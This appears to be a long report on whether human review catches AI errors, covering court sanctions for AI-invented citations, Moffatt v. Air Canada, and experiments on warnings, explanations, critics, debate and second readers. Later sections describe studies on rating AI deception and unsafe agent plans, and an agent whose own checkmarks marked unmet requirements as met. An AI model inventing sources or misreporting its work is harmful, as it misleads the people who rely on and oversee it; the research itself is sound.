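Court filings are the best-documented test of whether holding people responsible makes them check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023), a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Many other courts have since imposed penalties. Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database listed 2,203 matters worldwide by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year.

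Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on 12 October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. That is about 60% to 40%, the same split that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported for June. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in a little over nine months of 2026.

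Sanctions have not reduced the number of filings with invented cases. In *Harboring No Hallucinations*, Rodriguez (2026) goes further and argues that sanctions under Rule 11, the federal rule on signing court papers, have failed to deter lawyers. The counts are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because they include warnings and record decisions, which can come months after the filing. More lawyers may also be using AI. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private American firms used it for at least one purpose. If AI-assisted filings tripled while filings with invented cases only doubled, lawyers would have become more careful.

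The tools' error rates have changed too. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight successive ChatGPT models to draft legal documents. About 25% of the citations from early models were fake or had the wrong case name. The share fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Lawyers who checked as much as before could therefore have filed more invented cases.

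Charlotin said in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that the list had seemed to be growing exponentially until autumn 2025, but that additions had since levelled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. Demir's figure for 2026 works out at about 400 a quarter. Nobody has established how much of the slowdown is due to sanctions.

The typical fine may be too small to change lawyers' behavior much. Of Vaquill's 587 entries involving lawyers, 158 record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median of those payments is $3,000. If about 27% of lawyers who are caught pay $3,000, the expected payment is roughly $800. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours at $300 an hour, or $600. A lawyer who cared only about the fine would then check only if the chance of getting caught without checking were at least 74%. This estimate understates the deterrent,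 because a few payments are enormous (the largest was about $110,000) and lawyers also risk their reputations.

Oregon's appeals court has tried to make the cost more predictable with a schedule of penalties for false citations and quotations. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, reports that a lawyer with at least 15 false citations and nine invented quotations faced a minimum of $16,500. The court capped the fine at $10,000 because he had adopted new verification procedures. Comparing filings in Oregon with those in similar states without a schedule would test deterrence better than the national count does.

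Some lawyers seem almost impossible to deter from citing non-existent cases. Scientific American describes one in Alabama who promised not to do it again and then cited more at the end of the next sentence, although he was able to check whether they existed.

People without lawyers lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent a case, as Liu and colleagues note. A fine can't deter someone who doesn't know about the danger. The legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn points out that many of these people also have no good alternative, because most Americans cannot afford a lawyer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Once a court has warned them, requiring them to confirm that a case exists is fairly reasonable, because they can look up many cases in free databases. But 933 of the 2,203 matters involved a real authority that did not support the claim, and it can take legal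 training to notice that.

Responsibility can fall unevenly on people who rely on somebody else to check, as two cases in Charlotin's database show. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, had been disbarred when he sent his own lawyer three cases that Google's Bard had invented, and the lawyer filed them. The judge did not sanction Cohen, partly because Cohen could expect a licensed lawyer to verify the cases. Rodriguez lists this among the cases in which the lawyer also escaped sanctions. Another litigant, Karlen, hired an online consultant, supposedly a lawyer, to prepare his appeal cheaply. The consultant used AI, and the brief contained at least 22 invented citations. The court dismissed the appeal and ordered Karlen to pay $10,000.

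Courts are also starting to expect lawyers to catch fake citations in the other side's filings, and ABA Journal reports that several have criticised lawyers who did not. These lawyers are well able to check the citations, but their clients then pay for checking made necessary by an opponent's carelessness.

### Workers who could have found the error

In many of the lawyers' cases, the problem was that nobody made the effort to check. Le and Kunz studied this in service work in *When humans stop thinking*, which reports six experiments with 1,370 participants. In the first, participants played employees of a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contradicted the shop's instructions. One listed the shop as open 24 hours a day. Le and Kunz told some participants to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told others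 that a basic check would do and that no manager would look at the posts.

Participants who felt less accountable reported being more complacent about checking, and more complacent participants accepted more of the wrong posts. The same pattern appeared among 160 retail workers who reviewed an AI summary of customer feedback. It was strongest when the work was complicated and the participants had other urgent tasks.

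This evidence gives the defenders moderate support. The analysis linked accountability to accepting errors through participants' own reports of complacency, and it used how accountable people felt, which may reflect their character as well as their instructions. Most participants were also only imagining the job. More importantly, every error contradicted information in front of the participants, so finding it took no special knowledge. The experiments suggest that accountability could help the manager notice a wrong promotion date, but they give no reason to think it would help her notice an unsuitable model.

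The last experiment raises a difficulty for anyone writing a mandate. Participants handled a television warranty claim in which the AI's letter attributed the fault to the customer's power supply, although the diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect in the television. More complacent participants were more inclined to trust wrong output when they expected their employer to judge them on following the procedure, but this link disappeared when they expected to be judged on the result.

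A policy that asks only for a signature is closer to the first arrangement, so an employer might prefer to judge people by results. Judging by results works best on careless people, but it can be the least fair to people who lack the knowledge to check, because it is the most likely to punish the manager for a fault she couldn't have found.

### The airline and its chatbot

A Canadian case put responsibility on the company that offered the chatbot. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and Air Canada later refused to give the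 discount.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada suggested that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot. The airline argued that the right information was elsewhere on its website, but did not explain why customers should have to double-check one part of the site against another. It had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

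The Moffatt decision rests on who gave the information and who had reason to doubt it, not on whether Moffatt was able to find the error. Moffatt could have found it by clicking the link, but had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. Air Canada wrote the fare policy and could compare the chatbot's answers with it.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a clear term could have protected the airline. A prominent notice telling customers to confirm fares might have made Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot look less reasonable. The airline also never explained how the chatbot worked, which may not have been generative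 AI.

### User, employer or developer

People who care most about accountability want responsibility to fall on somebody who will act differently because of it, and that is not always the user. It is the user when she chose to use AI, knew the risk and could have done without it. It is the employer when he set the deadline, chose the tool or kept the savings, because fining the manager won't give her an analyst. It is the developer when it promises accuracy that its product lacks. Demir cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some of them advertised as free of hallucinations, gave false answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. A lawyer should still look up the cases, but a company that advertises its tool this way should share the cost when she doesn't.

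People who think a duty requires the ability to fulfill it would hold the user responsible for errors she could have found. They would also hold her responsible for using AI after a clear warning not to, if she had a reasonable alternative. They would hold the employer responsible for errors that could be found only with expertise it didn't provide, and the developer responsible for faults that it could measure or fix but its customers could not. Developers know far more than users about how often their models fail, but they don't know what each answer will be used for. If they had to pay for every court case their models invented, they might block legal questions altogether, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer.

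On both views, the lawyer is responsible for an invented case and Air Canada is responsible for its chatbot. The views differ on the manager's unsuitable forecasting method. On the accountability view, she might share the blame because she could have waited for an analyst. On the ability view, the company should bear nearly all of it because it allowed her to use AI for statistics and told her to verify the result. The ability view is more convincing in her case. She can fairly be held responsible for the promotion dates and for being honest about what she checked, but the company decided that a forecast could go out without a statistician's review.

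A written policy should not be enough to protect the company. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist. When he learned of the problem, he deleted the quotation marks but did not correct his misdescription of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 but spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. That seems fair, because he could have read the cases. The manager's company would not deserve the same protection for the same policy and training, because she would still be unable to judge the random forest.

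## Aids and prompts for the person who checks

The marketing manager's company could keep her as the reviewer and try to make her better at finding errors. It could warn her that AI makes mistakes, train her, or have her write down her own estimate before she sees the forecast. It could also change what she sees while she checks, for example by showing her the actual sales for the weeks the AI held back for testing. Each of these is worth doing if it raises her catch rate without raising her false-alarm rate too much. Many studies measure only one of these rates, and some measure neither.

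### Warnings

A warning stops an error only if the reader doubts the answer, checks it, finds the fault and acts on what she finds. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on people using AI advice and found that nearly all measured whether people followed the advice, but few directly measured whether they doubted or checked it.

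A warning mainly affects whether the reader doubts the answer. The manager caught 25% of the wrong forecasts when she read them all closely. If she had read only 40% of them closely, she would have caught about 10% on average. A warning could have raised that to 25% at most.

Researchers at Boston University tested warnings about specific weaknesses of ChatGPT, according to Scientific American. They told students that it tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks. Students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to check them. On the mathematics problems the warning had no significant effect, and students seldom checked the answers. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate a deadline at work. Comparing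 a summary with its source is also easier than redoing a hard calculation, which may partly explain the difference. The result doesn't show whether the extra checks caught any errors.

General warnings are very easy for organisations to add, but Blanchard and colleagues found that they had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one of the experiments, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how readily medical students took its diagnostic advice. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in which a warning lowered trust in AI-generated information in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article that people then read. Correcting the article's claims worked better, but that does not help a reviewer who still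 has to find the errors.

Making the notice easier to see may slow people down. In a pilot study for *Mind Over Machine* (Schneider and Kharlamova, 2025), users took longer to respond when ChatGPT's disclaimer was more prominent, and they did more to monitor and adjust their own work. But people can spend longer on an answer without catching more errors.

The wording of a warning also affects how people react to it. Respondents quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) liked reminders to check results but disliked reminders that AI gets things wrong. Many wanted to know how often it is wrong and exactly how to check it. One objected that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI."

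More specific information looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people caught more errors in three kinds of task after reading descriptions of where the AI tended to fail. The manager could make good use of a note that her AI ignores public holidays unless the user mentions them, because she knows when the holidays are. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" gives her nothing to look for. But somebody with more expertise has to discover the weakness, write the note, and rewrite it when the company changes its model.

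### A few minutes of training

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on 36 pupils in their final year at Estonian secondary schools. About half read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, which took just over four minutes on average. The others read only a brief introduction. All then worked on eight mathematics puzzles, each with a suggested solution from GPT-4o, and half of the solutions were wrong.

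Pupils who had read the full text rejected 51% of the wrong solutions, compared with 44% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rejected 37% of the right solutions, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. Overall, they made the right decision about 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. Reading the full text seems to have made pupils more suspicious of every solution without helping them tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

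The sample was small, and a longer course might do better. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which short texts reduced people's acceptance of wrong AI advice, though those used simulated AI systems. But the pupils in their study thought the text had taught them how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so a company that judged its training by asking staff whether they had learned something would have called this a success. Teaching the manager some statistics would take much longer, but it would address her lack of expertise.

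### Answering before the AI does

Another idea is to require people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Someone who has already thought about the question is less likely to accept the AI's answer uncritically, and if the two answers differ, she has a reason to look again. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which requiring a decision first could reduce over-reliance.

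The value of a disagreement depends on how good the person's own answer is. Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose that the person is right with probability p, whether or not the AI is. If the AI is wrong, she disagrees with it whenever she is right, which has probability p. If the AI is right, she disagrees with it whenever she is wrong, which has probability 1 − p. A disagreement therefore multiplies the odds that the AI is wrong by:

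p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, so the odds of an error are 1 to 3. If an expert who is right 90% of the time disagrees with the AI, that multiplies the odds by nine, to 3 to 1, and raises the probability of an error from 25% to 75%. If someone who is right 55% of the time disagrees, that multiplies the odds by only about 1.2 and raises the probability to 29%. If the person is guessing, and so is right 50% of the time, a disagreement leaves the probability at 25%.

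In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, everyone answered before consulting the chatbot, and they were right 55% of the time. They still caught only 37.5% of the chatbot's errors. Nobody skipped the first answer, so there was no comparison group to show whether answering first helped. It may have helped a little, but it did not make them good checkers.

Puppart and Aru's results also show how unreliable a non-expert's own answer can be. A pupil who rejected ChatGPT's solution had to choose from four other answers. In the 69 cases where pupils rejected a wrong solution, they chose the right answer 22 times (32%), while guessing would have given 25%. Results varied widely between puzzles. Pupils were right in 19 of 34 cases on two of them, but in only 3 of 35 on the other two. This evidence is indirect, because the pupils had already seen ChatGPT's reasoning, which may have misled some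 of them. But on the two harder puzzles, answers the pupils wrote down beforehand would probably not have been much use either.

By contrast, the teaching-video reviewers in Dong and colleagues' study had sound scores of their own to rely on. The manager is somewhere in between, because she cannot produce a proper forecast but can write down what the company sold in the same quarter last year and adjust it for this year's promotions. That figure would make her more likely to question a forecast that was twice as high as it should be. It would not help her with one that was 15% too high, because her own estimate could easily be off by as much.

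### Source passages and written explanations

The company could instead make the check easier. It could show the reviewer the part of a source that bears on the answer, so that she doesn't have to search for it, or it could have an AI explain why the answer is right. Both save time, but she still has to decide for herself whether the passage supports the answer, whereas the AI's explanation presents the answer as right.

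Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these aids in an experiment with 162 people. Participants judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were planted errors. A third of the participants could open the whole article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked most relevant. The rest saw an explanation by another AI.

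People who saw the explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were right. Those who saw the paragraphs accepted 64.7%, and those who saw the whole article accepted 71.5%. All three groups were equally confident and had similar overall accuracy, between 81% and 86%, but people who saw explanations were significantly worse at recognising wrong answers. The reported averages imply roughly the catch rates and false-alarm rates in the table below. The last two columns apply these rates to an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. In the first of these, the reader changes every answer she flags, which corrects the wrong answers and makes the right ones wrong. In the second, an expert who is always right decides on the flagged answers.

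| What readers saw | Seconds per answer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Errors left if the reader changes answers | Errors left if an expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 74% | 9% | 10.0% | 1.3% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 81% | 16% | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% | 4.8% | 3.0% |

If an expert handles the flags, the paragraphs are the best aid, and the explanations leave about three times as many errors as the paragraphs do. If the reader changes the answers herself, the explanations appear to be the best aid, but only because she changes so little. The resulting error rate, 4.8%, is almost the same as the 5% the company would get with no review. These figures are only a guide, because people might behave differently if errors were rarer than in the experiment.

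The experiment also tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. Irons and colleagues instructed the second AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. They told participants that this AI would check the answer and say whether it thought the answer was correct. An AI actually instructed to do that would presumably mislead fewer people.

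The three paragraphs also had a weakness, since they might not contain an item that a list had left out. When people checked lists or summaries, those with the whole article tended to do best, though their lead over those with paragraphs could have been due to chance.

### Quotations, verdicts and confidence scores

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a similar contrast without instructing the AI to defend anything. Their AI assistant checked sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. It searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict and a confidence score. The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant gave low confidence scores and was right only about 60% of the time. They showed different parts of its output to separate groups of about 70 people each.

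People working without help were right 69.3% of the time. Only one version of the help significantly improved on this, raising accuracy to 73.3%. It showed people the search results and selected quotations but hid the AI's reasoning and verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, the quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people's accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without them, which was not a significant difference.

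People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, reaching 84% to 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, so they gained nothing overall. This happened even though they had read several warnings that the assistant could mislead them, which is further evidence that a general warning doesn't protect people from a convincing answer.

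By a later round, people from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores now made people less accurate. Practice had helped more than any version of the assistant. A company that tested an aid on new reviewers could therefore find a year later that it was useless or harmful.

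People also disagree about what confidence scores mean. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took a score of 85% to be the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Scores meant to help people decide what to check could therefore lead them to skip checking altogether.

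Warren and colleagues then tested several confidence and source labels on 5,151 people. The labels slightly changed people's first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the label. The experiment measured how people perceived the answers, not how many errors they caught. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers, much as the lesson did in Estonia.

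### Clearer layouts

Some errors are visible in the AI's working, but the working is a long block of text. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, presented the same solutions to school mathematics problems in four ways: as ordinary text, as steps shown one at a time with matching colours for each quantity, as lines of simple code, and as a diagram with arrows joining each number to the next calculation. For example, a reader could trace the width of a bathroom from the question to the step that used it.

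The study's 125 undergraduates judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with ordinary text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with the other layouts, scoring highest with the diagram. The diagram also raised the share of errors they could trace to the exact step from 66.1% to 85.2%, and they were no slower with it.

However, nine of the ten solutions that each student saw were wrong. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, more than the average for any layout, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about false alarms. The improvement in finding the exact step is better evidence, because rejecting everything would not produce it. The students also knew enough mathematics to recognise a wrong step, and a better layout made it easier to find, but the manager would not be able to tell from a diagram of a random forest which step was wrong.

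AI agents, which carry out tasks by browsing websites and running programs, produce even longer records. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned these records for Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser. In their first study, before the redesign, users working with the agent got the cost of a family's aquarium passes wrong in ten of twelve attempts, partly because the records were tedious to read. The new design listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each item had a mark showing whether the agent had met the requirement and a link to the relevant screenshot.

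Twelve employees of a large technology company tried both designs. When they correctly rejected a wrong result, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the old one. But their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When they approved a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the old one.

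With so few people, all of these differences are uncertain, but the extra confidence has a plausible explanation. The marks came from the agent's own account of its work, so the reviewer saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Participants often checked what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. They also approved results because the process sounded reasonable. One participant wanted to know whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough but couldn't check, because a record of what an agent did doesn't include the websites it should have visited but didn't.

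### AI assistants for reviewers

An AI can also work alongside the reviewer, which can improve her average performance. In a four-week study of 67 people, participants were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news in sessions when a chatbot helped them, according to MIT Media Lab's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*. But average performance can improve even if people get worse at the cases where the assistant is wrong.

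*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) looked at those cases separately, using 3,957 items from eight sets of test questions. Some items asked for facts or cultural knowledge. Others asked whether an AI was being deceptive, whether an agent's plan was unsafe or which of two replies a person would prefer. 416 online raters gave 35,613 judgements, three for each item under each of three conditions. The most common of the three answers counted as the group's answer.

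In one condition, the raters had no help. In another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short argument, without marking any as the best. In the third, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered those where its confidence was high and left the others to the rater. It then combined the answers into a response for the rater to review.

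The raters' overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, and it barely changed with Sonnet's suggestions (61.7%) or Gemini's smaller questions (64.5%). But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with its suggestions. On the items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's questions. Accuracy on the items that the models got right rose enough to make up for this, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini. Unaided raters could have corrected a Sonnet error on 12.7% of all items, but raters with its suggestions could have done so on only about 7%.

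When raters checked plans for AI agents, they recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's questions. However, they became better at recognising safe plans when they had help.

Shi and colleagues do not claim that the assistance caused these differences. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so different kinds of people may have taken part in each. They also classified items by the answer each model gave when working alone, which was not always the answer the rater saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when working alone but not when assisting. This may partly explain why accuracy on one of these sets was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions than without them. On a set of questions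 about bias, accuracy was more than 30 points higher with either kind of help.

Even so, some details fit the idea that people adopted the AI's mistakes. When Sonnet's favourite suggestion was wrong but another on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on questions about preferred replies. Choosing at random would have been right at least 33% of the time. The raters did not know which suggestion was Sonnet's favourite, so they must often have found the same wrong answer convincing for themselves.

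Gemini was supposed to leave the hard parts to people, but on the cultural questions it filled in 96% of the smaller answers and left none for the rater in 86.5% of sessions. Dividing up a task can also leave the original question unanswered. Shi and colleagues report that this method failed on deception in an earlier project by some of the same researchers, because the smaller questions established what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

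### AI critics and debates

A critic is an AI that looks for faults in another AI's work and leaves a person to judge them. Leike suggested this approach for software bugs. The manager might never think to check whether the program had matched each week's advertising with the wrong week's sales. If a critic pointed to the two columns, she could compare the dates herself. She would have more trouble judging a complaint that the random forest had too many trees.

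The best-known test of a critic with human reviewers is OpenAI's 2024 work on CriticGPT. In Shi and colleagues' summary, the critic improved individual people's performance, but a person and the critic together did no better than the critic alone. Jain and colleagues note that a critic that reports more of the real faults also tends to report more false ones. The reviewer then has to reject the false ones, which a non-expert may be unable to do when the faults are technical.

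In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges who is right. Supporters hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to attack, and that the argument will narrow a difficult question to a point the judge can settle. In the manager's case, one AI might defend the choice of a random forest while the other replies that five weeks of sales are too few to test it. She could confirm that there were only five weeks, but she would still have to decide whether that was too few.

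In a simple debate that Jain and colleagues included in their experiment, raters saw one complete case that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate, with no replies. This neither improved nor reduced their accuracy, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. The raters may have ignored both cases. They did significantly better with the plain quotations. Showing both cases avoided the harm that came from showing a single case with its verdict, but it also removed the benefit.

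Earlier tests of debate also had mixed results. Shi and colleagues list a 2022 study by Parrish and colleagues, which found that a single round did not help people answer hard questions about a text, and a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, which found that debate could help people supervise unreliable experts. Debate seems to help mainly when the debaters know something the judge does not. Jain's raters were not a good test of this because they could search the web themselves. The manager would be a better test because she knows far less statistics than either AI. But the experiments that favoured debate don't show that it would work for a forecast, where both debaters could miss the same fault.

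### Evidence or another opinion

Verdicts, explanations and suggested answers mostly make people agree with the AI more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, this can raise people's overall accuracy while making them worse at finding the 5% of answers that are wrong, which is what a reviewer is hired to do. A company that measured only overall accuracy would miss this problem and conclude that the aid was working, though it could get most of the same gain by accepting the AI's answers without a reviewer.

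Quotations and source passages leave the decision to the reviewer. They also come from outside the AI, so they don't necessarily repeat its mistakes, though an AI that has misunderstood a question may choose the wrong passages. But evidence has helped reviewers only modestly. In Jain's experiment it added four points to accuracy, and only until people had some practice. In the experiment with articles about animals, people worked faster with the paragraphs than with the whole article but raised more false alarms. The case against giving reviewers another opinion is therefore stronger than the case that evidence will make them good at the job.

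The reviewer also has to be able to understand the evidence. No passage in Vietnamese would help the hospital clerk check her translated consent form, but a chart of the AI's predictions beside the actual sales for the five test weeks would show the manager how far off it had been, in televisions instead of squared units. A textbook could even help her judge the choice of method by telling her that a random forest cannot predict sales higher than any in the data it learned from, since she knows whether the company expects a record Christmas. But someone who knew statistics would have to realise that she needed to be told this.

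## Choosing, testing and replacing the reviewer

Warnings, training and better layouts still leave the marketing manager responsible for a check she can only partly do. Her company could instead give the statistical part to someone qualified, add a second reader, or have a computer do some of the checking. It could also test whoever does the check now to find out how many errors that person misses. All of these options cost more than writing a policy that requires a check.

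### Sending the work to someone qualified

Competence-matched review replaces a reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge with one who has it. The health rules described earlier require it, and the experiments suggest it helps, though experienced reviewers still miss many errors. Those experiments compared individuals and didn't follow a hospital or company before and after it changed its reviewers, so they can't show how many errors such a rule prevents in ordinary work.

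Amazon may not have the review rule that was widely attributed to it. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says CNBC obtained an internal note that promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, but that phrase could describe many measures other than senior sign-off.

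Amazon does confirm a weaker rule. After one of its cloud services had an outage in December, it introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use. Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, as the technology news site The Stack points out, so a junior engineer's reviewer could be another junior engineer.

Seniority may also be the wrong qualification. Amazon says that only one of the shopping site's outages involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In that outage, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an out-of-date internal wiki. A reviewer would have needed to know that the wiki page was old to catch the mistake, so a few years on the right team might have helped more than strong programming skills.

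Even a well-written rule needs enough reviewers. Suppose the manager's company has two analysts who can each spend ten hours a week on review, and a proper review of a forecast takes two hours. Together they can review ten forecasts a week. If AI lets the rest of the company produce forty, the analysts will have half an hour for each, and their signatures will be much weaker evidence that a forecast is sound. Companies that expect AI to reduce their headcount may lose reviewers just as they need more. Amazon cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly middle managers by Roytburg's account, and another 16,000 in January, though nobody has said how many of those people reviewed other people's work.

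In an essay published by the University of Hong Kong, Fahn and Li argue that overloaded decision-makers will be tempted to approve anything that looks polished. They cite Deloitte Australia, which agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report with apparent AI errors, including citations to papers that do not exist. A consulting firm has plenty of qualified people, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the errors. Fahn and Li would promote people for catching subtle errors, because companies now mostly reward producing documents. That might persuade good analysts to spend time on review, but it would not create more of them, so a company short of analysts would still have to choose which forecasts they review.

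### Two readers who work separately

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram and resolve disagreements through discussion or a third opinion. The benefit depends on how the programme combines the readings. Suppose two analysts each catch 70% of wrong forecasts, raise false alarms on 10% of correct ones, and make mistakes independently of each other.

If the company acts whenever either analyst objects, it catches 91% of the wrong forecasts but questions 19% of the correct ones. If it acts only when both object, it catches 49% and questions 1%. The best arrangement is to send disagreements to a third analyst with the same abilities. The company then catches 49% + (42% × 70%), or about 78%, and questions 1% + (18% × 10%), or about 3%. Both figures are better than one analyst's 70% and 10%. If 5% of forecasts are wrong, the third analyst has to read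 about one in five, so each forecast takes an average of 2.2 readings instead of one.

Real readers do worse than this, because a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026), standard reading by two radiologists found 73.8% of cancers at screening, while radiologists with AI support found 80.5% without raising more false alarms. The software rated the risk of each mammogram, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower.

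This is good evidence that software can do part of a second reader's job. It is less clear how much patients gained, because cancers diagnosed between screenings were only 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Breast screening also suits this approach unusually well. Most cancers that the readers miss are eventually diagnosed, so a programme can count its misses and compare one arrangement with another, but few offices keep any such record.

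A second reviewer adds very little if she has already seen the first one's conclusion. An analyst who opens a forecast that a colleague has approved will tend to look for reasons to agree. The company should give her the sales figures and the question, and hold back the AI's answer and her colleague's opinion until she has written down a rough estimate. Companies will be tempted to skip this step and just collect a second signature, because that is faster.

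### Sending people only the uncertain cases

If reviewers are scarce, a company could accept the AI's answer when it is confident and call in a person when it is not. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu and colleagues, tested the idea on 952 questions about facts, long texts, specialist subjects and deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly. The majority answer from up to three people recruited online was correct for 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between the two scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than the AI alone.

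On 8.9% of the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong, so a rule that used the people's answers on exactly those questions and the model's on the rest would have scored higher, at about 78%. But the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The rules ended up using the model's answer for 93% to 99% of the questions.

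The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from no gain. It also used one fairly small model and people with no special expertise, and experts could have corrected many more of the model's errors. But Xu and colleagues found that people and the model tended to fail on different things. In one set of tasks, people noticed signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model noticed sabotage hidden in routine operations. A company might therefore do better to route questions by type than by the AI's confidence. The manager's company could send every choice of statistical method to an analyst and every promotion date to the manager.

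Confidence is more useful with some models than with others, so a company has to measure how useful it is with the model it uses. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a method in *READY or Not*. The company sets a target for accuracy and uses past cases with known answers to find the cheapest review rule that meets it. It then freezes the rule and tests it on cases that were not used to choose it. Without this test, a company could try fifty rules and adopt one that met the target by chance.

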